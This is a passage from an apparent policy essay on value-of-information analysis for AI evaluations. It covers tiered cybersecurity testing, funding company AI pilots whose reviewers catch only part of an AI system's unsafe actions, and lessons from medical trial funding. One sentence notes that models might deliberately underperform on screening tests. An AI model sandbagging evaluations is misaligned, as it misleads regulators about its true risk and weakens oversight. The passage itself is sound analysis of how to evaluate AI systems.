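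Balancing is the least developed part of the framework. Mougan and colleagues call it an open challenge to determine how much information an evaluation provides and weigh that against its burden, and they expect the final choice to involve a value judgment. Decision value could help once the regulator has named a decision. In the running example, the test with 80% sensitivity and 10% false alarms is worth $4.6 million, and the test with 60% sensitivity and 2% false alarms is worth $4.4 million. If the first costs $1 million and the second $500,000, both are on the frontier, but the second has the higher net value ($3.9 million against $3.6 million). A regulator with a different threshold could still prefer the first.

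The paper also recommends tiered evaluation, in which developers start with cheap tests and move to costly ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. A regulator might at first require only HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of the three, then add BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk.

The savings depend on how many hazards the cheap screening test catches. Suppose it costs $50,000 and raises an alarm in 40% of harmless cases, and the official buys the $1 million test, with 80% sensitivity and 10% false alarms, only after a screening alarm. Assume the two tests miss hazards independently and that screening removes none of the second test's false alarms. If the screening test catches 95% of hazards, the net value rises from $3.6 million to about $3.8 million, because the official buys the expensive test less than half the time. If it catches only 85%, the net value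 falls to $3.1 million. The break-even sensitivity is about 92%, so a regulator should check the screening test's sensitivity carefully, especially if models might underperform on purpose.

### Paying for company pilots

Srivastava's proposal to fund company AI pilots by the value of what the company can learn from them also covers pilots much smaller than the eventual product. In one invented case, 1% of the actions an AI system attempts are unsafe, each one that gets through costs $200, and the company will accept losses of up to $300,000 a year. At the pilot's 300 cases a day, the expected loss is $219,000 a year without checks, which is within the limit. At the planned 1,644 cases a day, the company would have to stop 75% of the unsafe actions to stay within it, but its reviewers can check only 600 cases a day and would stop about 31%.

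A successful pilot would therefore be poor evidence that the company could safely expand. To value the pilot, the company has to work out what it would learn about the larger system, and either collect evidence at that scale or justify applying the pilot's results to it. The same problem arises when an AI institute uses a test of one model to judge thousands of copies working together. All the paper's cases are synthetic, and Srivastava notes that its thresholds need testing in practice.

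### Why the calculations have had little effect

One obstacle is that funders often haven't defined the decision. The British analysts needed to know exactly which treatments and patients each study concerned, but the summaries written for the panels were vaguer. Resources for the Future's *Value of Science 105* describes a similar case in environmental monitoring, where a scientist says only that a better forecast can help inform water quality management. In AI, Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. An analyst who doesn't know which misuse an indicator should detect can't specify the loss or precaution that the formula requires.

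The analysis also takes time. Each British case needed about six weeks of work spread over 10 to 12 weeks. The programme summarised 45 topics a year, so analysing them all would have taken more than five full-time analysts, and the team doubted that Britain had enough trained researchers. A funder can save the detailed work for expensive choices. If six weeks of an analyst's time costs $25,000, analysing a proposed $1.9 million trial pays for itself if there is at least a 1.3% chance that it will stop a worthless trial, but analysing a single $20,000 survey would cost more than it could save.

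Committees may also distrust the inputs. SWOG's cancer specialists found it hard to say how uncertain they were about a treatment. To limit optimism, the analysts surveyed whole disease committees instead of only the people proposing a trial, and showed them how earlier trials had turned out. Even an ordinary input such as price can change the result substantially. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* includes an Irish study of a leukaemia treatment in which perfect information was worth €314,000 in the main analysis and €1.15 million when the analysts varied the treatment's price.

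The health studies often assume that a result will stay useful for ten years. An AI test result may be out of date within a year, which would cut its value to roughly a tenth if the benefits arrive evenly. An AI funder who also assumed ten years would overvalue almost every indicator.

Carlson and colleagues think the main barriers are cultural rather than technical. People have reasons to defend their projects, as SWOG's researchers did when the estimates counted drug prices against them. The staff who run a long-standing indicator may likewise argue that stopping it would ruin the data series. They may be right, so a funder should ask them to estimate the loss and include it in the earlier calculation of whether to keep an indicator for another year.

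### What a rough calculation can find

Even a rough calculation can show that an indicator doesn't inform any decision. The funder asks who would act on the indicator, what they would do, and whether the most alarming or most reassuring plausible result would change their choice. Pannell Discussions applies the same test to monitoring in agriculture.

This check can work without an agreed prior. In the running example, the indicator with 50% sensitivity and 25% false alarms can change the official's choice only if the prior is between about 11% and 27%. Advisers who disagree about whether the prior is 2% or 10% should therefore agree that the indicator, used alone, has no value to the official. Before dropping it, the funder should check whether anyone else would act on it and whether it becomes useful when combined with another indicator.
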